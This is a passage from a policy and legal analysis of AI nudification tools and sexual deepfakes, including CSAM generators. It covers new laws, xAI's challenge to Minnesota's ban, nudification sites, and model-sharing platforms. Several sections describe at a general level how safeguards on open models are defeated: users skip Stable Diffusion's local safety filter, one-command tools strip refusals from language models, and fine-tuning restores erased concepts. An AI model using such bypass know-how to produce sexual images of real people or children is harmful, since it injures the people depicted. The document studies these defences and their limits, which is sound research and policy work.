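All of these investigations began after the event, and nearly eleven months later none has produced a penalty. The pictures on X largely stopped in January because xAI changed its software under pressure. This is some evidence that an open investigation can change a host's behaviour long before any fine, although press coverage, the threat of lawsuits and Musk's embarrassment must have contributed.

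### Laws against the tool

Several legislatures have now made it unlawful to supply nudification tools, whoever uses them, so a regulator can act before anyone has complained about a particular picture. Because almost any good image editor can be misused, legislators have to define which tools they are banning, and they have chosen quite different tests. Mai and colleagues compare the English and American tests.

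| Law | Which tools it forbids | Who can be liable |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Those made with the intention of producing CSAM; a separate offence covers generators of intimate images | Makers and suppliers; for CSAM tools, possessors too |
| Texas: Responsible AI Governance Act 2025 | AI systems whose sole intended use is producing CSAM or NCII | Developers and distributors |
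| Tennessee: HB 0769 | Tools designed for the purpose of creating CSAM | Makers, distributors and anyone who knowingly possesses one |
| Minnesota: HF 1606 | Any service that lets users nudify an identifiable person, unless the user needs substantial skill | Whoever owns or controls the service, and its advertisers |
| EU: AI Act, as amended in 2026 | AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or CSAM | Providers and professional users |

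Texas's test is the hardest for prosecutors to meet. A developer who can point to another genuine purpose, such as swapping friends' faces into film posters, can dispute "sole intent". Tennessee's "designed" is a little easier to prove, since prosecutors can argue from how the tool works. The English offence requires intent, not just capability, but the bad purpose doesn't have to be the only one.

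Only two of these laws, those of Tennessee and of England and Wales, make it a crime merely to possess a CSAM generator, so a private user can be guilty before making any images. Like the English ban on possessing CSAM, these laws help only once the police have the user's computer.

### Proving what a tool is for

Suppose police find a laptop with a general image editor and an add-on file that reproduces the appearance of one woman, Anna. Each has innocent uses, but together they can make nude pictures of her.

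Mai and colleagues cite research suggesting that abilities of this kind multiply when a model combines them. As a rough model:

P(nude picture of Anna) = P(nude body) × P(looks like Anna)

With invented values for a single attempt:

| What is on the laptop | Nude body | Looks like Anna | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor alone | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| The add-on, with an editor that avoids nudity | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
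| The editor and the add-on | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

Neither file does much without the other. Mai and colleagues suggest measuring "uplift", the amount by which a component increases a person's ability to make illegal images. Adding the add-on to the permissive editor raises the chance of success 35-fold, from 0.012 to 0.42, while adding the editor to the add-on raises it 60-fold, from 0.007 to 0.42. By this measure the editor contributes more, even though nearly everyone who has it uses it innocently. Uplift does not measure intent, which a prosecutor has to prove.

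Another suggestion is to measure propensity, meaning how readily a model produces sexual images compared with other content. This should work better for an add-on trained only on nudes, since it will tend to produce them whatever the prompt. But researchers have developed such measurements for language models, and courts have not yet had to decide whether to accept them for image generators.

The best evidence of purpose will often be where the file circulated and how its maker advertised it. A site name like "undress her" is proof of purpose, but private users advertise nothing and can delete their prompts. An offence based on intent therefore works best against people who sell the tool openly, whom a regulator can find even without the offence.

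English law now has a defence for organisations that the government authorises to test AI systems, because testing can itself produce illegal images. The defence is not yet in operation, and the United States has nothing comparable.

Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecution under any of these generator offences by November 2026. The English offences are only months old, so the lack of known prosecutions is weak evidence about whether they will work.

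### Minnesota's ban and the skill exception

Minnesota's HF 1606 avoids the problem of intent. It prohibits the owner of a website or program from letting users create a realistic image showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original photograph did not show. An investigator can prove a breach by uploading a photograph of a consenting colleague and checking whether the tool produces such an image.

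Mai and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which Daffalla, Chao and Zeng asked 155 face-swap services to put a face onto a nude picture. About 70 per cent (roughly 108) complied, and the rest refused because of some safeguard. Face-swapping is slightly different from undressing a photograph, and many of these services present themselves as harmless entertainment. A prosecutor in Texas would struggle to show that they exist solely for sexual fakes, but Minnesota's test would quickly catch many of them.

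A definition based on function also covers general-purpose software, and the legislators seem to have recognized this problem. They exempted services that require, in the law's words, "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator". This protects conventional photo-editing software, which people with enough skill and patience could always use to make nude images.

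It may also protect much of the local software. A user typically has to install an interface, choose a model, find the right add-on file and learn which settings work to make such pictures at home. A distributor could argue that this takes substantial technological skill. The state could answer that the skill isn't "individualized", because thousands of people follow the same tutorial, and that each picture takes one click once the software is running. The state's argument looks stronger for a packaged program that installs itself than for a bare model file, which does nothing until somebody sets up software to run it.

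No court has interpreted the phrase, and what it covers will keep changing as the technology does. A coding agent can now install and configure an image model for someone who has never done it before, so the human creator contributes very little skill. A service that counts as exempt in 2026 could lose its exemption without changing, because setting it up has become so easy. The exception also gives suppliers a reason to leave their tools slightly awkward to use.

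Two other parts of the law matter more for local use. The duty falls on whoever owns or controls the service, and nobody controls a model that is already on a stranger's hard drive. The ban also concerns body parts not shown in an original photograph, and a model that draws Anna from scratch with an add-on file has arguably not altered any photograph of her. However a court reads the skill exception, HF 1606 applies mainly to hosted tools.

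### xAI's First Amendment challenge

The Minnesota Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House with one vote against, and the governor signed it in May 2026. The civil penalty can reach $500,000, and victims can sue. xAI sued the state's attorney general on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricts speech based on its content and is too broad.

AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a timeline of the case, shows that the courts have decided little. On 31 July the judge refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On 4 September he refused a longer injunction, mainly for the same reason, and found that the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favour. He did not discuss whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis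 put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI had asked the lower court to stop enforcement against itself, so the order may protect only xAI, though Reuters describes the whole law as halted.

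Masnick, who has no sympathy for the apps, set out the case against the law on Techdirt just before it took effect. In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court had upheld an earlier state law against sharing private sexual images. The court accepted that the earlier law restricted protected speech, but found that it survived strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and narrow drafting. The law met this standard because it punished only intentional sharing without consent, where the person shown could expect privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, journalism and science.

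HF 1606, at least as Reuters summarises it, applies according to what the tool allows, regardless of whether the person shown consents. A woman who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction could not lawfully get that picture from an easy-to-use service, even using her own photograph. Masnick also points out that the law isn't limited to images of children, which could have been a much safer basis. The state had defended the law by citing a "staggering amount" of CSAM from products like Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool.

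Masnick's point about consent is strong, and a legislature could meet it by adding an exception. The exception would change little, because a website can't tell whether the woman in an uploaded photograph consented, and a cautious company would still refuse everyone. But it would leave room for a clinic that checks its patients' identities, and it might decide the case. HF 1606 is easy to enforce because it applies regardless of intent or consent, but that also leaves it open to constitutional challenge. The intent-based laws in Texas and Tennessee are much safer in court, but as far as is known no prosecutor has used either.

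### The European ban

The EU has banned AI nudification by amending the AI Act's list of forbidden practices, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Another clause covers CSAM. Fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

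This is closer to Minnesota's approach than to England's, but with the consent condition that HF 1606 seems to lack. For general-purpose tools, what matters in practice is their safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may sell a system in the EU only if it has adequate technical measures against such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Nobody knows yet how many failures make a safeguard inadequate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

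The ban does little about private users because the AI Act places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. Although the ban mentions using a forbidden system, someone running a model privately on a laptop faces only their country's criminal law. Releasing a system openly does not exempt its supplier, because the Act's exception for free and open-source systems excludes forbidden practices. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights with no interface may count only as a model.

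Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when the Commission has yet to finish a case about CSAM under the rules it already had. Her complaint seems fair for X, but less so for the typical nudification site, which is far too small to be subject to the systemic risk duties that the Digital Services Act places on the largest platforms.

### Nudification sites and app stores

Mai and colleagues cite an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that nudification sites receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The number of people who make pictures must be lower, since most visitors may only look and the same person on two devices may count twice. The targets also seem to be changing. Mai and colleagues cite a study of 4chan which found that 55.8 per cent of the people in nudified pictures were not celebrities, against 4.7 per cent in earlier research, though part of the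 increase may be because the earlier studies looked at other communities.

The longest-running attempt to close such sites is in San Francisco, where the city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of them in August 2024. The 16 sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. About a year later his office said that ten were offline or no longer open to people in California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and to stay out of the business.

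This is a good result for a city government, and it needed no new AI law. It is less clear whether the lawsuit reduced the number of victims. The 16 sites had about 33 million visits a month before the lawsuit, and the later estimate for the whole market is 40 million visitors a month. These figures count different things, so they can't measure the lawsuit's effect, but they give no sign that the market is shrinking. A site that blocks Californians still serves everyone else, and Californians can get around the block with a VPN.

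Britain has also punished a nudification site, but for lacking robust age checks, according to *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a note by the law firm Katten. Ofcom used the rule it had, as the FTC did when it wrote to such companies about takedown requests. The age-check rule protected children from seeing the pictures but did nothing for the women in them.

On 3 December, the second day of the European ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is far too early to call the ban a failure, but this suggests that the operators did not rush to comply. Many are anonymous or outside Europe, and a fine of 7 per cent of turnover does little to deter a company that regulators cannot find.

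Apps are easier to stop, because most phone users get them through Apple or Google. Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. An app store can remove a program that advertises undressing. A general photo editor that will do the same thing when asked is much harder to catch, because the store would have to test it by trying to make the pictures. Mai and colleagues add that repainting part of a photograph can bring back an ability to draw nudity that a model's developer thought it had removed. An app could therefore pass a test of its ordinary functions and still produce nude images once a user combined them.

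Many of the remaining sites probably run on open-weight models, because the large commercial generators mostly block this use and small operators can't train their own models. When a regulator closes such a site, the operator still has the model and can reopen under another name within days. Customers can also download a model and run it themselves, leaving regulators no host to fine.

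## Stable Diffusion: what a developer controls after release

A nudification site can reopen within days because the model behind it is usually a public file. The best-known such model is Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Steven Anderegg allegedly installed on his laptop. Stability AI, a London company, released it on 22 August 2022 with university researchers in Munich and the New York company Runway.

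### The choices of 2022

The developers' most lasting choice was which pictures to train on. They used parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web. The linked pictures included nudes, celebrities and the work of living artists. After researchers found real child abuse images among them, the group behind the list published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change models already trained on the old one.

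Stable Diffusion's developers also shipped a safety filter, a separate program that checked each finished picture against a set of sexual concepts and blacked it out if it came too close to one. The filter ran on the user's own computer. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that anyone who has the code and the weights can run the generator without such a step. Instructions for doing so spread within days of the release.

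In November 2022 Stability AI tried a stronger measure for version 2. A classifier scored every training picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be pornographic, and the company left out everything that scored above 0.1. Such a strict threshold also discards many harmless pictures of people. Users complained that the new version drew bodies badly, could not produce nudes, and ignored the names of artists and celebrities, though a new component for reading prompts caused part of the trouble with names. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the threshold at 0.98, and conceded that the first filter had removed too many pictures of people.

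Many users never moved to either and stayed with version 1.5, which Runway had published in October while Stability AI was still holding it back. Nudity was one reason, but hobbyists had already made many add-on files for the 1.x versions, and these did not work with version 2.

In August 2024 Runway deleted version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. Other people had copies, and it stayed available from their accounts. This is what anyone should expect. If N people hold a file, and each has a small chance r of putting it back online after the original disappears, the chance that nobody does so is:

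P(gone) = (1 − r)^N

If 10,000 people held the weights and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule (both figures are invented), the chance that none of them would break it is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Beijing group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes release as a one-way step. Release also ends the developer's ability to repair copies that others hold. A company that hosts its model can fix it for every user at once, whereas an open developer can only publish the fix and hope that people install it.

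### Open image models since then

Stability AI is now one of many suppliers of open image and video models. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs in Germany, which began releasing the open FLUX models in 2024. Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen-Image for pictures and of its Wan models for video. Tencent has published the weights of HunyuanVideo, and the Israeli company Lightricks published those of its video model LTX-2 in January 2026. Researchers still use the old Stable Diffusion models. Li, Xiong and colleagues ran the experiments in *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026) on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0.

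The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a scientific review backed by about 30 countries, states that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM.

The best-known lawsuits against Stability AI concern copyright in the training pictures, not what users make. A group of artists sued in California in January 2023. Getty Images sued in London, where the High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model does not store them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point and got permission to appeal. Although the ruling is about copyright, it does not help prosecutors who want to treat a model's weights as a collection of illegal images.

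### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave certain pictures out of a model's training data, so that users have no filter to switch off. This approach works rather well for language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) removed hazardous material from the training text of open models, then tried to teach it back through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), longer than earlier work had tested its safeguards.

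The result for images is much worse. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested removing all pictures of children from the training data, so that a model could not combine them with sexual content. The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. If the filter missed even a small share of the children, a few extra prompting attempts produced the picture. If it missed none, fine-tuning could still restore the concept. The researchers concluded that current filters give limited protection when a company hosts the model and none when the weights are public. The filtered models were also worse at drawing children for ordinary purposes.

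I think both results are right, and that they differ because of how much the model would have to learn. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Knowledge of a weapon is a large body of connected facts. An image model trained without nudes can already render skin, bodies, poses and lighting, so the missing part is small, and an add-on file can supply it.

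Filtering is also limited to future models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that some developers still do not screen their training data for abuse images, and that older models trained on unscreened data remain easy to get.

### Training a model to refuse

Most chatbots have learned dangerous material and are trained to decline requests for it. If a model's weights are open, other people can remove those refusals by training the model further or editing its weights. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had done this. The search found 8,608 repositories, with 43.1 million downloads by September 2025.

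These totals are rough. The search terms included "roleplay", which does not necessarily mean that anyone removed a safeguard. The site counts downloads, not people, and someone who sets up a new machine may download the same file again.

The study then put 50 unsafe requests, on matters such as fraud and disinformation, to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least in part with 80.0 per cent of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. The two small groups contain different models, so the gap does not measure what modification does to a given model, though it is too large for this to matter much. One of the unmodified models, a small one from DeepSeek, complied with 39 per cent, so the other four must have averaged about 14 per cent. Size made no clear difference, as some modified models with 14 billion parameters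 complied as often as models with 70 billion.

Sokhansanj left out image generators because they are smaller and because people modify them and run them at home far more often. The 80 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate for Stable Diffusion, which was never trained to refuse in this way.

Removing refusals has also become easier. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted an average of about 89 newly modified language models a month on Hugging Face before November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to a single command, and about 338 a month in the months that followed. In April 2026 members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of such models, and one member spoke of a black market. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, pointed out that people get the models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets.

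### Making safeguards survive further training

The closest equivalent to a refusal in image generators is concept erasure, in which the developer retrains a finished model so that it no longer produces certain content, such as nudity. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested what happens when an ordinary user later fine-tunes such a model for an innocent purpose. They used several methods to erase the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion, then taught each resulting model to draw one particular dog, using four photographs. The table gives the share of attempts that still produced a gun.

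| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Evasive prompts, before | Evasive prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE (their own) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

The guns came back even though nobody was trying to restore them. Certain parts of the network, called stable attention heads, change little when users fine-tune a model, and if they have been altered, further training tends to return them to roughly their original state. Fine-tuning therefore undoes an erasure that relies on these parts. The new method leaves them alone and makes its changes elsewhere. When the team switched this protection off, the rate for ordinary prompts after fine-tuning on the dog pictures rose from 0 to 34 per cent, so the protection accounts for most of the gain.

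Erasing a concept from the model helps with users who mean no harm, but someone who wants nude images can train the model to make them again. Li, Xiong and colleagues accept that their method, like the others, offers no general guarantee against someone who deliberately reteaches the erased concept. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a similar technique for language models. A law requiring developers to make their safeguards irremovable would therefore demand something nobody knows how to do. De Gregorio makes the same objection to liability proposals that would in effect make developers responsible for preventing modification.

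### Staged and gated release

A developer can also release the weights in stages, starting with a small group, or give them only to applicants it approves. Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to researchers who applied, and the files leaked onto 4chan before the public release. Meta's first Llama language model leaked in much the same way in 2023, about a week after Meta announced it for approved researchers.

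An access gate stops working once someone who has passed it uploads a copy. Sokhansanj notes that copies on other people's Hugging Face pages can often be downloaded without the login that the developer required, so the developer no longer has a full list of who has the model. Modified models are also copied. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of 2.4 each, mostly by people who had no part in the modification. These copies remain after the original is deleted.

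The delay before release still matters because it is the developer's last chance to change its mind. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous the worst version would be, and released gpt-oss after concluding that this version was not substantially more dangerous than what was already available. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed, but OpenAI had tested for that, so their appearance does not show that the decision was wrong. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that developers should set lower warning thresholds for a model they intend to open, because they will have no controls left after release.

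De Gregorio suggests releasing the core weights openly and limiting sensitive components to vetted users, though he admits that this is technically hard. For an image generator, the developer would need to hold back the ability to draw nudes, which again means filtering.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

Stable Diffusion was released under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), a type of licence that lets people use a model freely except for a list of forbidden purposes. Stable Diffusion's list includes breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, and harassing people, but it has no general ban on nudity. Google's licence for its Gemma models does forbid sexually explicit content, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

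The terms are meant to travel with the model:

1. The developer licenses the model to a first user, subject to the list.
2. If that user passes on the model, or a version he has adapted, he must include a copy of the licence.
3. He must also write the forbidden uses into his own agreement with the next person, as terms that can be enforced.
4. The next person has the same duties towards whoever comes after.

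Anyone who offers the model through a website also has to bind their customers to the license's use restrictions. A nudification site that runs on Stable Diffusion therefore probably breaches the license in several ways.

In practice the terms are rarely passed on. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had any licence. RAIL licences covered 12.1 per cent, which must refer to the licensed models and so means roughly 79,000. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed popular models into the software that uses them. When a model's licence restricted use, the software kept a licence of that type in 0.4 per cent of cases. Nearly all the rest had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. Not every such case is a breach, because a program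 that fetches the model from Hugging Face when it starts has arguably not passed on a copy, but its users are still unlikely to see the restrictions.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by some of the same researchers, checked whether models and data sets include the text of their licences. Of 4,077 Hugging Face models labelled with one of three common permissive licences, 95.8 per cent lacked the full text, as did 96.5 per cent of 1,015 data sets. Only 3.2 per cent of the models had both the text and a copyright notice. The audit did not cover RAIL licences, for which a missing text would matter more. Most developers know roughly what the MIT licence allows without opening it, but they would have to read a RAIL licence to learn which uses it forbids.

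Hosting a model makes its licence terms even harder to see. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor built a product for over a million daily users on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, without mentioning the model at launch. Users received answers from a server, not a file with a licence attached, so almost no one concerned could see the obligations that still existed.

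### Who could sue

The developer holds the claim under the licence. A woman whose colleague has used Stable Diffusion to make a nude picture of her is not a party to the licence and has no obvious right to enforce it. She has to rely on the criminal law or on any claim she has for misuse of her image.

The developer could sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement, but each claim has a weakness. Contract damages normally cover the developer's own loss, and Stability AI loses nothing when a stranger generates an image at home. It could ask for a court order telling the user to stop, but only if it knew who the user was. Copyright would give it stronger remedies, and Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues note that American courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences through copyright. But those conditions concerned copying and credit. It is much less clear that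 using a lawfully copied program to harass someone infringes copyright, or that copyright protects weights at all, since a machine calculated them. Yuskeselieva says courts have yet to settle how software licences apply to models.

A user whose copy of the weights came without the terms can argue that he never agreed to them. But then he has no permission either, and if copyright protects the weights, his copy is unlawful whatever he does with it.

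As far as is known, no developer has gone to court over the forbidden uses in a RAIL licence. The closest case, xAI's suit over Grok, depended on the user having an account. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking" and say that scanning software can show which model a program uses but not what people do with it. The licence therefore fails at the same step of enforcement as the criminal law, and the police don't enforce it.

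Licences probably have more effect on companies. A firm that sells a photo editor has lawyers, customers and assets, so if the licence forbids a use, the firm has a reason to block it in its own product.

### One developer abroad

Suppose a country requires its developers to filter their training data, and a developer elsewhere ignores the rule. People who want to misuse a model can pick any that is public, so what counts is the most capable one for their purpose:

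Ability available = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Each c is the chance that a given developer's model produces the forbidden picture on one attempt. If four developers reduce c from 0.6 to 0.05 and a fifth stays at 0.6, the average falls to 0.16 but the maximum is still 0.6. A determined user can switch to the fifth model and have the same chance of getting the picture as before.

Data on modified language models suggests that people switch base models easily. 10a Labs found that models of Chinese origin were the basis for 1 per cent of new modified releases in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Since then the share has stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. The report attributes this shift to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models, because people who strip safeguards use whatever good model they can get. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of the release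 of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

A legislature can in principle regulate the fifth developer. De Gregorio observes that the EU's AI Act applies as soon as a model is available in the EU, for instance on Hugging Face, wherever its maker is. Collecting a fine from a company with no European business is harder. The Act also exempts free and open-source models from most of its duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", a category aimed at models far larger than an image generator that runs at home.

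Z.AI helped write a risk framework, which suggests that not all foreign developers are indifferent to risk. But the framework is voluntary, and one company staying out is enough to satisfy the formula.

The maximum applies to people who are willing to search. Others use whatever is popular and give up if it doesn't work. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people who would make a sexual fake with the leading model would not look for another. A duty on that model's developer would then stop those 600 until someone builds a convenient website on the fifth model. The duty also achieves more where newer models still make noticeably better fakes. For a still picture of one person, the models of 2022 and 2023 with later add-on files are good enough, and no rule can recall them. Convincing video is newer, so keeping the best video models from generating nudes could limit offenders to cruder results as long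 as no unfiltered rival catches up.

Developers have a duty not to train on real images of child abuse, regardless of what anyone else releases. Training on these images exploits the children in them again, even if the model is never misused. A regulator can check the training data before release, when it can still locate the company, inspect its records and impose a penalty that matters to it.

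## Civitai and Hugging Face: sites that share models

Most people who run an image model at home get their files from a sharing site, where anyone can post or download models and add-on files. Hugging Face is the largest and hosts AI models of every kind. Civitai, a smaller American site, specialises in images and video. Neither company can see what users do with the files on their own computers. But users who don't make their own files have to get them somewhere, and during the download they may depend on a company that regulators can identify and that needs banking services.

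### How many models imitate real people

Uploaders on Civitai could tag their files as "Celebrity". *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models with this tag up to December 2024, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs. A first look showed that nearly all were meant to produce photographic likenesses of particular people, usually named in the model's title, so the paper treated the whole group as deepfake models.

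Writers often round this figure to 35,000 and describe the files as generators of non-consensual sexual images, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate pictures, so they could judge a file's purpose only from its labels. About 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy", and only 77 files had the tag "nude". But at the time Civitai banned sexual images of real people while allowing models that could make them, so uploaders had good reason to avoid that tag. A likeness file also doesn't need to contain nudity, since the base model can supply the body, as in the earlier example of Anna.

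Of the 100 most downloaded files, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a group. Nearly half of the subjects worked in film or television, 25 were musicians, 14 performed in adult films and 13 were online personalities. These 100 files, 0.3 per cent of the total, accounted for 9.6 per cent of the downloads. Some people further down the list were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

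The researchers also labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand. About 2,080 imitated real people, 96 per cent of them women. Only 197 of these were on Hugging Face, which already banned content published without the consent of the people in it. The company seemed to enforce the ban mainly when somebody complained.

Some uploaders wrote that they had made such a file with only 20 photographs, and many people who use social media have that many pictures of themselves online. One video tutorial promised a finished add-on in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, though a card like that is expensive. The researchers did not test these hobbyists' claims.

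A small group uploaded most of the celebrity models. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded any, 1,397 had shared only one. The other 1,407 had uploaded about 33,000 files, or 96 per cent of the total, and one account had uploaded 975. Civitai could have removed most of the supply by acting against about 1,400 of its own accounts, whereas the police would have had to trace 15 million downloads.

### The card companies and the ban of May 2025

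Civitai earned money from memberships and from Buzz, a virtual currency that users spent on making images. Customers mostly needed a card to buy either, so Civitai depended on card payment processors. In April 2025, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes under pressure from these processors, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai also stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

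The card processor withdrew anyway, a day earlier than Civitai had announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), which told users to buy Buzz before the cut-off. On 22 May Civitai banned all models and images based on real people, even harmless ones such as fan art of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) explained that specialist payment firms would not continue talks without the change. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had signed three days earlier, but that Act requires platforms to remove images, not models.

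Civitai turned to cryptocurrency and bank transfers in the meantime. In October it relaunched Civitai Green as a separate site without sexual content (Civitai, 2025), while the main site kept its adult material. *From Regex to Real-Time*, the company's account of its moderation that year, names Stripe as its card processor. Tensor.Art, a rival to which many users had moved their models, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July, also under pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

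In about a month, the payment firms achieved what no legislature had tried, without having to prove anything about any user. Their pressure also affected a good deal of lawful material. In the United States, a government that banned drawings of legal fetishes would have to defend the ban in court, whereas a card processor can stop serving the customer. The pressure works only on sites that want to sell something.

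### Where the files went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before it removed them. Users were already organising an archive on Discord, a chat service, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one in seven of the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months earlier. It is a smaller share of what Civitai held by May, because users had been adding almost 2,400 a month. But if the archivists saved the popular models, the archive would meet far more than a seventh of the demand.

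Other files appeared in places where there is no company to ask to remove them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual fakes, reports that the sharing of resources for making them spiked briefly on 4chan in July and August 2025, two months after the ban. Users posted add-ons through file-sharing services and torrents. Three-quarters of the requests for resources came from people who wanted to make images themselves. The timing suggests that the ban pushed sharing to 4chan but doesn't prove it.

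In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) give the widest count of image models that their makers advertised for harmful purposes. They searched eight sharing sites and found 23,947 such models by the end of May 2026. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, they saw large numbers of these models suddenly move to CivArchive, an index that records models, links to copies stored elsewhere, and publishes no content rules.

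| What Wang and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful models on Civitai and CivArchive together | 79.33% of the total |
| Models that a sharing site had mirrored from another | 40.76% |
| Models still available after their original site banned them | 11.99% |
| Models for imitating real people | 935 |

Civitai still had 10,678 of these models, more than any other site. Wang and colleagues counted a model as harmful if at least one of seven sites restricted what it was for, so their total includes many models for cartoon pornography and unlicensed film characters, much of which Civitai never banned. The 935 models of real people are a better test of the new rules. This is far below the 2024 figure of 34,439, which fits a ban that worked on the open sites, though the two teams searched in very different ways.

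Enforcement looks less promising on forums. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers for sexual fakes. They report that the models users shared there for making sexual images are difficult to remove from the internet permanently. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked 4chan and two other forums after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, and report that each had more posts in one year than the now-closed site MrDeepfakes had in seven.

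All of these figures count files or posts, so they don't show how many people looked for a celebrity model on Civitai after May 2025, found nothing and gave up. Those are the people a ban on a popular site is most likely to stop. Hugging Face publishes monthly downloads for each model, so a researcher could compare downloads of the re-uploaded files with their earlier downloads on Civitai, but nobody seems to have done this.

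### Regulators in Australia and Britain

Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces industry standards that have applied directly to sites distributing AI models since December 2024. In November 2025 the Commissioner announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after her office raised concerns about Australians misusing models from the site. Under the new terms, everyone who uploads a model must take steps to reduce the risk that people use it to make child abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must act when it learns of a breach or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million.

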